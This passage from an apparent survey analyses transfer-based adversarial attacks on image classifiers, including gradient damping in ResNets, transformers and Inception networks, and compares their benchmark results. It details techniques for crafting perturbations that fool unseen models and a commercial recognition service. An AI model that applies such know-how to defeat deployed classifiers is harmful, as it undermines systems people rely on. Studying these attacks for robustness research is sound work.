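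The reason for wanting a small gradient is that Fang and colleagues, like Guo and colleagues before them, expect more linear surrogates to transfer better. They measure how far the loss is from linear by the error of its first-order approximation, which satisfies

$$|\ell(x+\delta)-\ell(x)-\delta\cdot\nabla\ell(x)| \le |\ell(x+\delta)-\ell(x)| + |\delta\cdot\nabla\ell(x)|.$$

A smaller gradient reduces the last term. But the damping factors change only the backward pass, so the loss is as nonlinear as before. Replacing $\nabla\ell$ with a shorter vector can make the approximation worse even though it lowers this upper bound.

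Unlike SGM, which damps all branches uniformly, the search tends to close branches that reinforce the shortcut and keep those that oppose it. In the one-dimensional example with branch derivatives 0.5, −0.2 and 0.4, the network's derivative is smallest when the factors are 0, 1 and 0.

The experiments used 1,000 images, ε = 16 and ten steps. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, LLTA fooled 11 ordinarily trained targets 86.67% of the time on average, compared with 79.36% for LinBP and 77.18% for SGM. The table shows how the success rates, in percent, changed when Fang and colleagues removed parts of the attack. The last column covers four Inception-based targets with some form of adversarial training.

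| Attack | Ordinary targets | Adversarially trained targets |
|---|---|---|
| Complete LLTA | 86.67 | 46.18 |
| Random factors around 0.5, no search | 80.38 | 34.90 |
| Searched factors, no random variation | 71.07 | 38.35 |
| No meta-learning | 74.43 | 28.58 |
| No damping factors | 57.95 | 28.48 |
| SGM | 77.18 | 28.58 |

Against ordinary targets, random variation contributed more than the search. Without random variation, the searched factors did worse than SGM's single fixed factor, even though LLTA still resized the images and used meta-learning. This is evidence against choosing γ to make gradients small. The search was more useful against adversarially trained targets, where removing it lowered attack success by 11 points.

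Having many separate factors matters less. Averaged over ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 surrogates, the full attack reached 86.56%, and a version with one common factor reached 83.39%.

LLTA uses far more computation than SGM in this comparison. Each step of SGM takes one gradient, while each step of LLTA takes at least 75 with the published settings, about 25 for the search and 50 for the held-out variants. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that this makes LLTA unsuitable when an attacker has little time. They also tested the attacks on Google's commercial image-recognition service with 100 images. LLTA removed the original top label from the service's answer for 42 of them, LinBP for 37 and SGM for 22. The difference between LLTA and LinBP is small for a sample of that size.

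### Moving images away from the data

IAA is based on a different observation. *Rethinking Adversarial Transferability from a Data Distribution Perspective* (2022) reports that some images fool several models when a little random noise is added, and that adversarial examples made from these images transfer especially well. It suggests that these images lie in regions where natural images are rare. Models have had little training there, so an attack that moves any image into such a region should fool many models.

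IAA scales down the residual branches, which reduces the influence of the later layers, and replaces each ReLU with a SoftPlus. A common form of SoftPlus is $\log(1+e^{\beta u})/\beta$, which approaches ReLU as β grows. IAA tunes both changes so that the attack direction agrees better with the direction in which natural images become rarer. According to *Rethinking Adversarial Transferability*, attacks transferred better with IAA in every case tested and outperformed the best methods of the time.

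Wang and colleagues, in the longer article on SGM, adopt the same measure of agreement. If $p(x\mid y)$ is the probability density of natural images of class $y$, the gradient of $\log p$ points towards more typical images, so its negative points away from them. The alignment is the average inner product

$$A = \mathbb E_{y}\,\mathbb E_{x\mid y}\big\langle u(x),\ -\nabla_x\log p(x\mid y)\big\rangle, \qquad u(x)=\frac{\nabla_x\ell}{\|\nabla_x\ell\|_2}.$$

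Here $u$ is the attack direction scaled to length 1, and for SGM the damped gradient takes the place of $\nabla_x\ell$. (The article prints the first line of the formula without the minus sign, but its description and its second line both require it.)

Nobody knows the density of natural images, but there is a way to remove it from the formula. The inner expectation is the integral of $-u\cdot\nabla p$, and integration by parts turns this into the integral of $p$ times the divergence of $u$, provided the density falls to zero at the edges. A random vector $v$ with independent standard normal entries then gives an estimate of the divergence:

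$$A = \mathbb E_{y}\,\mathbb E_{x\mid y}\,\mathbb E_v\Big[v^\top\,\frac{\partial u}{\partial x}\,v\Big].$$

One can take an image from a dataset, compute the attack direction there and at a point slightly further along a random vector $v$, and measure how much the direction changes along $v$. Averaging this change over many images and random vectors gives the alignment without a model of the data. Score matching, a technique for learning the gradient of an unknown log-density, is based on the same idea.

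Suppose a class has two-dimensional inputs, normally distributed with mean μ and variance 1. An attack that moves every input straight away from μ has an alignment of $\mathbb E\|x-\mu\|$, about 1.25. The divergence of that direction is $1/\|x-\mu\|$, which also averages about 1.25. An attack that moves every input in the same direction has an alignment of zero, because it moves as many inputs towards the mean as away from it.

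A linear classifier with a single output score always produces such a constant direction, so its alignment is zero for any data. This is hard to reconcile with the idea behind LinBP and LLTA that more linear surrogates transfer better. It also suggests a reason for IAA to use SoftPlus. A ReLU network is linear within small regions of its input, so inside a region the direction can change only through the loss function. With SoftPlus, the direction changes smoothly everywhere, and the estimate can capture the change.

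The measure describes a single small step along the unit-length gradient. The attacks in these experiments use the sign of the gradient and usually take ten steps, so higher alignment does not necessarily mean that the final adversarial example is further from the data.

### The 2024 proposition

Wang and colleagues use the alignment to argue for damping. Their proposition concerns a model with two inputs, two output scores and one residual block, $\hat y = x + g(x)$. For an input of class $i$, the loss is the hinge loss $\max(0,\ 1-\hat y_i)$, which stops falling once the correct score reaches 1. The proposition assumes that the Jacobian of $g$ has a Frobenius norm of at most 1, and that

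$$0 \le \frac{\partial^2 g}{\partial x_i^2} \le \frac{\partial^2 g}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}.$$

It then asserts that some γ between 0 and 1 gives SGM an alignment at least as high as the ordinary gradient's. This would hold even if SGM did not improve alignment, and the proposition does not specify which γ works.

As long as the hinge loss is above zero, the damped gradient for an input of class 1 is

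$$-\Big(1+\gamma\frac{\partial g_1}{\partial x_1},\ \ \gamma\frac{\partial g_1}{\partial x_2}\Big).$$

As γ approaches 0, this becomes $(-1, 0)$ for every input, so the alignment approaches zero. If the ordinary attack has a negative alignment, strong enough damping always raises it, but only by making the attack independent of the input. That does little to explain why the attack would fool other models.

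The interesting case is an ordinary attack that already has a positive alignment, and there the stated conditions do not seem to be enough. Let both components of $g$ be $0.1x_1x_2$, and let the data of both classes lie where both inputs are between 0 and 0.9, with densities that fall smoothly to zero at the edges. The repeated second derivatives are 0, the mixed ones are 0.1 and the Jacobian's norm stays below 0.2, so every condition holds. For class 1, the divergence of the attack direction is then roughly

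$$0.02\,\gamma^2 x_1,$$

and for class 2 it is the same with $x_2$. Both increase with γ, so any damping lowers the alignment, and γ = 0.5 reduces it to about a quarter. (If one uses the formula without the minus sign, the same block is a counterexample for data with negative inputs.) The proposition therefore needs some further condition, for example on the signs of the block's first derivatives.

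Even with such a condition, we could infer little about a deep network from the proposition. A single block has only two paths, and damping changes the balance between them in a simple way, but 16 blocks have 65,536 paths, whose contributions can reinforce or cancel one another. The layers before the first block then change the gradient's direction again before it reaches the pixels. Wang and colleagues call the proposition one type of explanation in a specific setting and rely on experiments for the rest.

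Estimating a real surrogate's alignment at several values of γ would test the idea more directly. If density explains SGM, alignment should peak near γ = 0.2 for a ResNet and near γ = 0.5 for a DenseNet, the values at which Wu and colleagues found that attacks transferred best.

### Other explanations for the benefit of damping

Wu and colleagues' explanation was that the shortcuts carry low-level features that networks share. Another explanation is that an ordinary attack overfits the surrogate. *Enhancing Adversarial Example Transferability with an Intermediate Level Attack* (2019) says that adversarial examples typically exploit the particular architecture and features of the network that produced them, and Fang and colleagues also attribute poor transfer to overfitting.

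The two explanations overlap, because an attack that overfits to one network would rely on features that only that network uses. The intermediate-level attack, which enlarges a perturbation's effect on a chosen hidden layer, was a response to overfitting, but Fang and colleagues explain its use of earlier layers by the low-level features that networks may share.

Ghost Networks is good evidence that an attacker can reduce overfitting without favouring the shortcuts. Its branch weights stay close to 1, yet it raised the average success rate of MI-FGSM attacks crafted on ResNet-50 by ten percentage points. The poor results from a single fixed ghost fit this explanation, since an attack can overfit one ghost as easily as it can overfit the original network. LLTA's dependence on random variation also supports it.

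However, overfitting alone does not explain why an attacker should damp the branches rather than the shortcuts. SGM uses the same factor throughout, so its benefit cannot come from changing the surrogate between steps. Wu and colleagues' first experiment with ResNet-18 also made no such changes, and transfer improved when the gradient bypassed the last two branches. The branches therefore seem less transferable, at least in the later layers. Comparing random factors that average 1 with equally variable factors that average 0.5 would show how much damping the branches adds to the benefit of variation.

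The density explanation accounts less well for results on adversarially trained targets. SGM barely helps against models trained on their own adversarial examples, but it should help if damping moves images to regions where models in general have had too little training. A possible reply is that adversarial training covers exactly the neighbourhood of the data that an attack can reach within its budget. In that case, the attack's success depends on how the target was trained as well as on how rare the image is.

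Targeted attacks are another difficulty. *Towards Understanding and Boosting Adversarial Transferability from a Distribution Perspective* (2022) proposes that an untargeted attack should push an image out of its own distribution, and a targeted attack should pull it into the distribution of the chosen class. The alignment in the 2024 proposition measures only the push. SGM also makes targeted attacks transfer better, so an explanation must also cover why the damped gradient leads towards the chosen class.

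*Proving Common Mechanisms Shared by Twelve Methods of Boosting Adversarial Transferability* attributes the success of IAA, like that of SGM and LinBP, to smaller interactions between the parts of a perturbation. Its proof for IAA treats the method as a way of fine-tuning the surrogate, and covers only a single attack step and a network with ReLUs, although IAA uses SoftPlus. The proof gives no reason to prefer interactions to density as the cause, because a change to the surrogate could easily affect both.

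## Damped gradients in vision transformers and Inception networks

If damping works because the shortcuts carry the transferable part of the gradient, it should not help in a network without shortcuts. Wang and colleagues provide a test in their article on generalized "skip connections" (2024, since revised) by applying SGM to vision transformers, which have two shortcuts in every block, and to Inception networks, where most blocks have nothing similar.

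### The transformer block

The two residual branches of a transformer block are its attention layer $A$ and its small fully connected network, a multilayer perceptron (MLP) $M$. The MLP processes each token, the vector that represents one image patch, separately. The block computes

$$z' = z + A(z), \qquad z_{\text{out}} = z' + M(z').$$

If $J_A$ and $J_M$ are the Jacobians of the two branches, the derivative of the block is $(I+J_M)(I+J_A)$. SGM multiplies each Jacobian by γ:

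$$(I+\gamma J_M)(I+\gamma J_A) = I + \gamma J_A + \gamma J_M + \gamma^2 J_MJ_A.$$

| Path through the block | Term | Weight | Weight at γ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both shortcuts | $I$ | 1 | 1 |
| Attention only | $J_A$ | γ | 0.6 |
| MLP only | $J_M$ | γ | 0.6 |
| Attention and MLP | $J_MJ_A$ | γ² | 0.36 |

For SGM, a transformer block is two residual blocks in a row, so ViT-B, a standard vision transformer with 12 blocks, has 24 branches and about 17 million paths. ViT-B applies nothing after the additions, so its shortcuts are true identities and the formula is exact.

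Unlike a ResNet, ViT-B predicts the class from an extra classification token, which starts as the same learned vector for every image. Only attention moves information between tokens, so the gradient must pass back through at least one attention branch to reach the image patches. Paths made up only of shortcuts and MLPs therefore contribute nothing to the gradient at the pixels, and every contributing path has at least one factor of γ. The sign step discards this common factor, so damping in ViT-B favours paths with a single attention branch over longer ones.

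### ViT-B as the surrogate

Wang and colleagues first repeated the ResNet-18 routing experiment on the last block of ViT-B, again with VGG19 as the target. Bypassing both the attention and MLP branches raised the success rate by 2.32 percentage points, compared with almost ten for bypassing two branches in ResNet-18. Bypassing only the attention branch raised it more than bypassing only the MLP branch.

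The main experiments used ten steps, ε = 16 and γ = 0.6. Damping raised PGD's success rate from 16.34% to 21.04% on VGG16 and from 25.99% to 32.57% on TNT-S, another vision transformer. The rate rose on all ten targets, by 1.2 to 6.6 percentage points. The attack remained weak against convolutional networks, with success rates of 10.25% on ResNet-152 and 9.13% on Inception-v4.

Damping helped the stronger attacks by different amounts. On TNT-S, the one that transforms different blocks of the image in different ways rose from 68.39% to 78.14%, a larger gain than PGD's, but some others gained less than PGD. Damping also helped with MLP-Mixer, a related network that uses MLPs in place of attention, so the benefit does not depend on attention. Wang and colleagues report a similar gain for adversarial text passed between language models, which also consist of transformer blocks.

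Two sets of entries in the article's tables look like copying errors. For ViT-B, one feature-based attack with SGM has the same ten success rates as a different attack without SGM. In the table of defences, PGD and another attack have identical values against one adversarially trained model, so the 2.2-point gain for PGD there is uncertain.

### Inception: damping every layer

A typical Inception block sends its input along four parallel paths. One is a single convolutional layer, one is pooling followed by a convolutional layer, and the other two have two and three convolutional layers in a row. Wang and colleagues multiply the gradient by γ at every layer with learned weights, which excludes pooling. With $P_1$ to $P_4$ as the Jacobians of the four paths, the damped derivative is

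$$\gamma P_1 + \gamma P_2 + \gamma^2 P_3 + \gamma^3 P_4 = \gamma\,(P_1 + P_2 + \gamma P_3 + \gamma^2 P_4).$$

(The article adds the outputs of the paths, whereas Inception networks concatenate them. The gradients add up at the block's input in either case.)

The γ in front of the bracket does not affect the signs. Inside the bracket, the one-layer paths have weight 1, as the shortcut does in a ResNet, and the three-layer path has weight γ², or 0.36 when γ = 0.6. Suppose the four paths contribute 0.3, 0.1, −0.2 and −0.4 to the derivative for some pixel. The ordinary sum is −0.2, but with γ = 0.6 it is $0.18+0.06-0.072-0.086 = 0.08$, so the attack moves the pixel in the opposite direction.

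The table shows success rates in percent for PGD with and without SGM.

| Surrogate and attack | VGG16 | DenseNet-201 | SENet-154 | TNT-S | Inception-v4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, PGD | 16.34 | 10.04 | 7.58 | 25.99 | 7.61 |
| ViT-B, PGD with SGM | 21.04 | 13.33 | 10.73 | 32.57 | 9.13 |
| Inception-v3, PGD | 29.74 | 14.07 | 11.81 | 10.04 | 29.63 |
| Inception-v3, PGD with SGM | 45.43 | 21.40 | 20.07 | 17.17 | 44.90 |

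Damping helped attacks generated on Inception-v3 more than those generated on ViT-B. Across the ten targets, it raised success rates by 47% to 95% in relative terms for Inception-v3 and by 20% to 44% for ViT-B. For example, when the block-transforming attack was generated on Inception-v3, its success rate against VGG16 rose from 44.94% to 80.59%. However, the comparison favours Inception-v3 because γ = 0.6 is close to the best value for that network but not for ViT-B.

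Damping also helped with P-DARTS, a network designed by automated search. In an attack on ResNet-50, DenseNet-201 and Inception-v3 together, damping with a milder γ of 0.8 raised PGD's success rate on TNT-S from 29.86% to 42.07%.

### Path length and the identity shortcut

The gains with Inception-v3 fit the earlier suggestion that an identity shortcut helps only because it is a short path. On that view, gradients transfer better when they pass through fewer learned layers. Wang and colleagues also tested removing one of the four paths from the backward pass of Inception-v3. Success against VGG19 was highest, at 35.34%, without the three-layer path, which supports this view.

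Two other results make the path-length explanation less convincing. In one variant of the attack, Wang and colleagues applied γ only once, on the longest path of each Inception block. This still favours short paths, though less strongly. Even so, success on VGG16 fell from 29.74% to 28.86%, and no target showed a gain of even one point. In ViT-B, an MLP branch and an attention branch each add one step to a path, yet damping only the MLPs did not improve transfer, so the kind of layer on a path evidently matters as well as the number of layers.

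Inception-v3 also has something like a shortcut. In each of the two blocks that reduce the resolution of its feature maps, one path consists only of max-pooling, so the rule does not damp that path's gradient. Like a shortcut, max-pooling has no learned weights, though it is not the identity. A network whose parallel paths all contain learned layers would be a cleaner test.

### How much to damp each branch

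The best value of γ was about 0.2 for ResNet-50 and about 0.6 for Inception-v3. For ViT-B, Wang and colleagues report only that smaller values tended to work better. They suggest that Inception-v3 needs a higher value because strong damping makes the gradient vanish along the short paths. But a factor shared by all paths cannot change the gradient's signs, so a more likely reason is that the rule damps long paths several times. At γ = 0.2, the three-layer path keeps only 4% of its weight relative to the one-layer path.

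According to the article's main text, the surrogate determines the best γ, but according to an appendix, the target does. Both recommend tuning γ on a known target and then attacking an unknown one, which makes sense only if the target has little effect on the best γ.

Wang and colleagues also gave the attention and MLP branches of ViT-B separate damping factors. Transfer was much more sensitive to the attention factor. Some damping of the attention gradient helped, but discarding it completely made the attack worse than ordinary PGD. They argue that attention captures meaningful features at several scales, so removing its gradient loses too much information. A simpler reason is that, given ViT-B's structure, no gradient reaches the pixels without the attention gradient.

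### Pay No Attention

*Towards Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Vision Transformers* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2021) proposed an earlier attack, Pay No Attention (PNA), which stops only part of the attention block's gradient. Later papers sometimes describe PNA as skipping the block's gradient, so it can appear to be the same method that failed here.

An attention layer computes its output in two steps. From the tokens $Z$ it calculates queries, keys and values using the learned matrices $W^Q$, $W^K$ and $W^V$. The queries and keys determine the attention weights $S$, which set how much each token takes from every other token, and the output is a weighted average of the values:

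$$S = \operatorname{softmax}\!\left(\frac{ZW^Q(ZW^K)^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad Z_{\text{out}} = S\,ZW^V,$$

where $d$ is the size of each query. A small change $dZ$ in the tokens changes the output in two ways:

$$dZ_{\text{out}} = S\,(dZ)\,W^V + (dS)\,ZW^V.$$

PNA treats the attention weights as constants, which removes the second term. The first term remains, so the gradient can still flow from the classification token to the patches through the values.

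Suppose two tokens have the single features 2 and 1, and $d$ and all the learned matrices equal 1. The first token's attention weights are 0.88 on itself and 0.12 on the second token, so its output is 1.88. The ordinary derivative of this output with respect to the two tokens is (1.20, −0.09), whereas PNA computes (0.88, 0.12). Raising the second token's value directly increases the weighted average, but it also shifts weight towards that token, which lowers the average by more because its value is the smaller of the two. PNA ignores this shift in weight, so its derivative for the second token is positive instead of negative.

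Wei and colleagues divided the 12 attention layers of ViT-B/16 (ViT-B with 16-pixel patches) into three groups and tested all eight combinations of keeping and dropping this term. The fewer layers kept it, the better the attack transferred. Dropping it from all 12 layers gave a success rate of 42.47%. The paper gives the rate without PNA as 29.92% in its introduction and 26.97% in its ablation, so the gain is either 12.55 or 15.50 points. Wei and colleagues argue that the attention weights are highly specific to the surrogate and that PNA also reduces interactions between patches.

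Their full attack changes only a random 130 of the 196 patches at each step and adds a term that favours larger perturbations. It reached 59.15% against other transformers and 36.23% against ordinary convolutional networks. When they also damped the MLP branches with γ = 0.5, the rates were 63.48% and 52.31%. The ablation used a different set of images, so the size of these gains is uncertain. Still, damping the MLPs seems to help when the attack also modifies the attention gradients, though it had no effect on its own in Wang and colleagues' experiments.

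### Token Gradient Regularization

In *Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Vision Transformers with Token Gradient Regularization*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2023) proposed TGR, an attack that removes extreme values from the gradient inside each block. In each channel of the MLP input, and of the input used to compute the queries, keys and values, TGR sets the gradient to zero for the tokens where it is largest and smallest. For the attention weights, it removes the rows and columns of the gradient that contain the most extreme entries.

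TGR also scales the remaining gradients, by 0.25 for the attention weights and the MLPs and by 0.75 for the queries, keys and values. It therefore includes a version of SGM for the MLP branches and a softer version of PNA that keeps some of the gradient through the attention weights. Scaling alone does not account for the results, because transfer improved when Zhang and colleagues removed one token at each extreme instead of none. Transfer declined when they removed more than three at each extreme.

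Zhang and colleagues attribute the improvement to lower variance in the gradient. The average variance in ViT-B/16 was 4.4 with TGR and 38.7 with MI-FGSM. This is weak evidence for their explanation, because multiplying a gradient by a number between 0 and 1 lowers its variance without changing its direction.

In the TGR ablation, as in the other experiments, the attention branch mattered most. Applying TGR only to the attention weights of ViT-B/16 raised the average success rate on eight transformers from 56.2% to 67.4%, while applying it only to the MLPs raised it to 57.3%. The eight include ViT-B/16, which every version of the attack could be expected to fool. The MLPs contributed more when TGR was also applied to the attention weights, queries, keys and values, where adding them raised the average from 69.7% to 73.6%.

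Zhang and colleagues also compared the attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images. Every attack used ε = 16, ten steps and momentum. The table gives average success rates in percent over seven other transformers and four ordinarily trained convolutional networks (CNNs). PiT-B, CaiT-S/24 and Visformer-S are variants of the vision transformer.

| Surrogate | Targets | MI-FGSM | SGM | PNA | TGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
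| ViT-B/16 | Transformers | 49.9 | 58.9 | 62.8 | 69.8 |
| ViT-B/16 | CNNs | 29.0 | 27.8 | 38.8 | 42.7 |
| PiT-B | Transformers | 36.7 | 61.6 | 63.9 | 78.7 |
| PiT-B | CNNs | 32.0 | 44.1 | 54.6 | 68.0 |
| CaiT-S/24 | Transformers | 70.1 | 81.5 | 79.2 | 84.8 |
| CaiT-S/24 | CNNs | 43.7 | 46.4 | 52.1 | 54.0 |
| Visformer-S | Transformers | 42.5 | 37.3 | 54.9 | 62.7 |
| Visformer-S | CNNs | 40.8 | 37.4 | 52.1 | 62.2 |

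TGR has the highest average in every row. SGM helps much less consistently. It raised the average on transformers by 25 points with PiT-B but lowered both averages with Visformer-S, which replaces parts of the transformer with convolutions. In transfer from ViT-B/16 to CNNs, it did slightly worse than momentum alone, whereas Wang and colleagues found a gain for every CNN when they added SGM to PGD without momentum. Zhang and colleagues kept each rival attack's original settings. SGM's were chosen for ResNets and DenseNets, so it might do better with a γ tuned for each transformer.

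### Adding backward paths

SGM, PNA and TGR weaken or remove parts of the gradient, whereas Virtual Dense Connection (VDC) adds to it. In *Improving the Adversarial Transferability of Vision Transformers with Virtual Dense Connection*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2024) leave the forward pass unchanged but add connections to the backward pass that carry back the gradients of deeper attention maps and MLPs. They report average improvements over earlier attacks of 8.2% when transferring between transformers and 7.2% from transformers to CNNs.

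Wang and colleagues obtained weaker results with VDC. With ViT-B as the surrogate, VDC fooled TNT-S 31.93% of the time, compared with 32.57% for PGD with SGM and 39.45% for TGR. SGM was ahead of VDC by less than a point on each of the ten targets, and TGR was ahead of both. Adding SGM raised VDC's rate on TNT-S by 4.06 points, to 35.99%, but raised TGR's by only 1.57 points, to 41.02%. TGR probably gains less because it already damps the branches.

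In *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attack on Vision Transformer*, Ming, Ren and colleagues (2024) argue that setting the largest token gradients to exactly zero, as some earlier attacks do, is too aggressive and overlooks interactions between layers. They report an average improvement of 10.1% with an adaptive method. In *Enhancing Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Vision Transformers*, Zhu and colleagues (2024) combine rescaled gradients with changes in the frequency domain and report average improvements of 33.54% on transformers and 42.05% on CNNs. The two papers compare their methods with different rival attacks, so these percentages do not show which method is better.

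In *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision Transformers via Forward Propagation Refinement* (2025), Ren, Zhao and colleagues refined the forward pass of transformer surrogates, arguing that earlier refinement methods had changed only the backward pass. *ViT-EnsembleAttack* (2025) instead uses several transformer surrogates at once.

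## The transfer attacks compared under one protocol

Most of the success rates given so far come from the teams that designed the attacks, and each team chose its own images, budget, targets and baseline attacks. In their 2026 survey, Wang and colleagues ran more than a hundred transfer attacks under the same settings, so the methods that edit a residual network's gradient can be compared more directly.

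### One surrogate, thirteen targets

The benchmark uses 1,000 images with ImageNet labels, a perturbation budget of 16/255 and ten steps of 1.6/255. The attacks in the table below use ResNet-50 as the surrogate, and they use the MI-FGSM update unless they have their own. The targets are four convolutional networks, including ResNet-50 itself, four vision transformers and five defences. One defence is an adversarially trained network. Another, randomised smoothing, classifies many noisy copies of the image and returns the most common label. The other three try to remove the perturbation before classification.

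The table gives success rates in percent. The first and last columns are published figures, and the middle three are averages of the published rates for individual targets. The Distribution Relevant Attack (DRA) retrains the surrogate, while the other attacks keep its trained weights.

| Attack | All 13 models | Without ResNet-50 | Three other CNNs | Four transformers | Adversarially trained target |
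|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 38.3 | 33.1 | 49.6 | 22.8 | 40.6 |
| SGM | 46.5 | 42.1 | 64.9 | 33.9 | 41.3 |
| LinBP | 46.6 | 42.1 | 72.1 | 30.7 | 41.3 |
| IAA | 48.1 | 43.7 | 70.5 | 33.1 | 42.1 |
| BPA | 66.5 | 64.0 | 92.1 | 58.0 | 43.9 |
| LLTA | 68.7 | 66.5 | 91.8 | 62.7 | 47.7 |
| DRA | 86.4 | 85.8 | 96.5 | 82.0 | 70.8 |

Including the surrogate, ResNet-50, among the targets raises the average success rates of the weaker attacks more than those of the stronger ones. MI-FGSM fools ResNet-50 99.9% of the time, and excluding the surrogate lowers its average by 5.2 points, compared with 2.5 for BPA. On the other 12 models, BPA succeeds almost twice as often as MI-FGSM.

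SGM and LinBP have the same average on those 12 models, but LinBP did better against all three convolutional networks, and SGM did better against two of the transformers, PiT (33.5% vs. 22.7%) and Swin (41.9% vs. 37.2%). Li and colleagues had found much the same split with 13 other targets, so it probably reflects the attacks more than the choice of images.

LLTA scores 2.5 points higher than BPA on the 12 models, but it needs far more computation. Wang and colleagues recommend that future papers report the computation each attack needs, but they don't report it in their own tables.

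### Mistakes that no attack caused

The success rate of about 41% against an adversarially trained network may be inflated, because it includes any mistakes that the target would have made without the attack. Wang and colleagues do not give the target's error rate on clean inputs.

The adversarially trained target's ordinary error rate seems to be high, because weak and strong attacks succeed against it at similar rates. I-FGSM, a weak attack, fooled VGG-16 36.5% of the time and fools this target 39.7% of the time. BPA fooled VGG-16 96.9% of the time but fools this target only 43.9% of the time. The lowest rate for any untargeted attack on this target in the benchmark is 38.4%, so most of the 41% is probably ordinary error.

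*Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports the missing figure for a different adversarially trained network. The study compared 23 attacks on 5,000 images that four convolutional networks all classify correctly, again with a ResNet-50 surrogate and a budget of 16/255. The adversarially trained target had a clean accuracy of 77.8%, so it misclassified 22.2% of the images without any attack. The success rate was 22.6% for MI-FGSM, 22.7% for SGM and 23.1% for LinBP.

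A simple correction removes the ordinary mistakes. If $e$ is the clean error, $s$ is the reported success rate and the attack corrects no mistakes by accident, the share of correctly classified images that the attack spoils is

$$\frac{s-e}{1-e}.$$

In Zhao and colleagues' test, this is $(0.227-0.222)/0.778$, or about 0.6%, for SGM. In the 2026 benchmark, using 38.4% as a stand-in for the unknown clean error gives about 5% for SGM and 53% for DRA. The correction is approximate because perturbations sometimes turn a wrong answer into a right one. Ordinary PGD scored 22.1% against the target with a clean error of 22.2%, so it must have corrected slightly more images than it spoiled.

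Targeted attacks offer a partial check, since an ordinary mistake rarely lands on the class that the attacker has chosen. One of the strongest in the benchmark, which learns which transformations to apply to the image, made VGG-16 give the chosen class 80.5% of the time. Against the adversarially trained network it succeeded 0.2% of the time. (Targeted attacks are also harder in general, so this does not measure the clean error.)

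Randomised smoothing seems to have a similar floor, with success rates of 26.2% for I-FGSM, 28.6% for SGM and 33.2% for BPA. All the gradient-editing attacks therefore have nearly the same success rate on two of the 12 targets, so their averages understate the differences between them. Excluding those two targets increases SGM's lead over MI-FGSM from 8.9 to 10.5 points.

### Unequal comparisons

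Wang and colleagues found that many newer attacks do worse than older ones that their designers hadn't compared them with. VMI-FGSM, a 2021 attack that adjusts each gradient using the gradients at nearby images, averages 52.7%, while AdaMSI-FGM, published three years later, averages 39.9%. Several attacks that transform the image do worse than a similar method from 2020. Some designers had also compared their image transformations only with attacks that change the update rule, which are generally weaker.

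Zhao and colleagues found that one such advantage came from the number of altered copies of the image that an attack uses for each gradient. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate and ResNet-50 as the target, variance tuning, the technique in VMI-FGSM, succeeded 68.62% of the time using 20 copies. The older diverse-input attack (DI) succeeded 65.38% of the time with one copy and 76.46% with 20. When the attacks used the same number of copies, DI did better than all the later transformations they tested.

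In the 2026 benchmark, VMI-FGSM is three points ahead of DI, about the same gap as in the unequal comparison. The benchmark uses the same images, budget and number of steps for every attack, but other settings vary, so a difference in the number of copies may explain this ranking too.

Both teams advise comparing attacks within the same category, but they define the categories differently. Zhao and colleagues class variance tuning as an image transformation because it adds noise to the input, while Wang and colleagues class it as a change to the gradient update. A designer could therefore follow the advice and still avoid comparing a new attack with a stronger one, by choosing the scheme that puts them in different categories.

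Even a fixed number of steps can favour some attacks. Zhao and colleagues found that attacks with momentum reach their best transfer within ten steps and may then get worse, whereas most others keep improving for longer. They ran SGM, LinBP and IAA for 50 steps without momentum. The table compares their results, in percent, with those of the 2026 benchmark for attacks from ResNet-50 on Inception-v3.

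| Attack | 50 steps, no momentum | 10 steps with momentum |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline (PGD or MI-FGSM) | 43.6 | 37.4 |
| SGM | 55.4 | 45.9 |
| LinBP | 82.8 | 47.5 |
| IAA | 83.9 | 55.2 |

LinBP leads SGM by 27 points in one test and by less than two in the other. The number of steps is a likely reason, but it may not be the only one, because the images and some settings also differ. Guo and colleagues found that LinBP helps long attacks much more than one-step attacks, so ten steps may be too few for it. Zhao and colleagues propose plotting success against the number of steps instead of reporting one value.

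They also handicapped SGM by setting γ to 0.5, although Wu and colleagues had found that 0.2 works best for ResNets. Their figure for SGM against DenseNet-121 is 90.3% in one table and 79.1% in another. The lower figure would mean that SGM did no better than PGD, which reached 79.6%. That seems unlikely, because SGM beat PGD by more than ten points on each of the other three undefended targets.

The 2026 benchmark's entry for Ghost Networks also calls for caution. It appears in a table of attacks computed on ResNet-50, VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3 together, where the plain four-model attack fools each of them at least 99.4% of the time. Ghost Networks fools ResNet-50 99.3% of the time but Inception-v3 only 51.6%, as one would expect if ResNet-50 were the only surrogate. Its 9.9% rate on Swin also looks like a misprint, since plain MI-FGSM from ResNet-50 reaches 28.1%.

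Wang and colleagues attribute Ghost Networks' low average of 43.9% to too little diversity among the ghosts. If the attack really had one surrogate, the fairer comparison is with MI-FGSM on ResNet-50, at 38.3%, and Ghost Networks does better. With a more typical value for Swin, its average would be about 46%, level with SGM and LinBP.

Two practical details can also change the results. The torchvision library has updated its pretrained ResNet weights, and the new ones are more robust than the old, so two papers that report results on ResNet-50 may have used different networks. Some researchers also test adversarial images without saving them first. With steps of 1.6/255, a pixel that moves up six times and down four ends 3.2 levels above its original value, a fractional value that an ordinary image file cannot store. Wang and colleagues recommend using the updated weights and saving every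 image before the test.

Attacks with the same budget can also differ in how visible their changes are. Zhao and colleagues compared original and altered images using LPIPS, a score based on neural-network features that is meant to match human perception, with higher scores for larger differences. PGD scored 0.175, SGM 0.180, LinBP 0.196, IAA 0.205 and MI-FGSM 0.290. The damping in SGM thus improves transfer with almost no extra visible change, while the momentum in MI-FGSM makes the perturbation considerably easier to see.

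Researchers who design new attacks still choose which attacks to compare them with. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports better transfer than six baselines. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* (Niu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) claims an advantage over the best existing attacks. Both attacks search for perturbations around which the surrogate's loss stays high, so that small differences between networks matter less. The benchmark's table of gradient-based attacks includes neither, so how they compare with BPA or LLTA is unknown.

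### Retraining the surrogate

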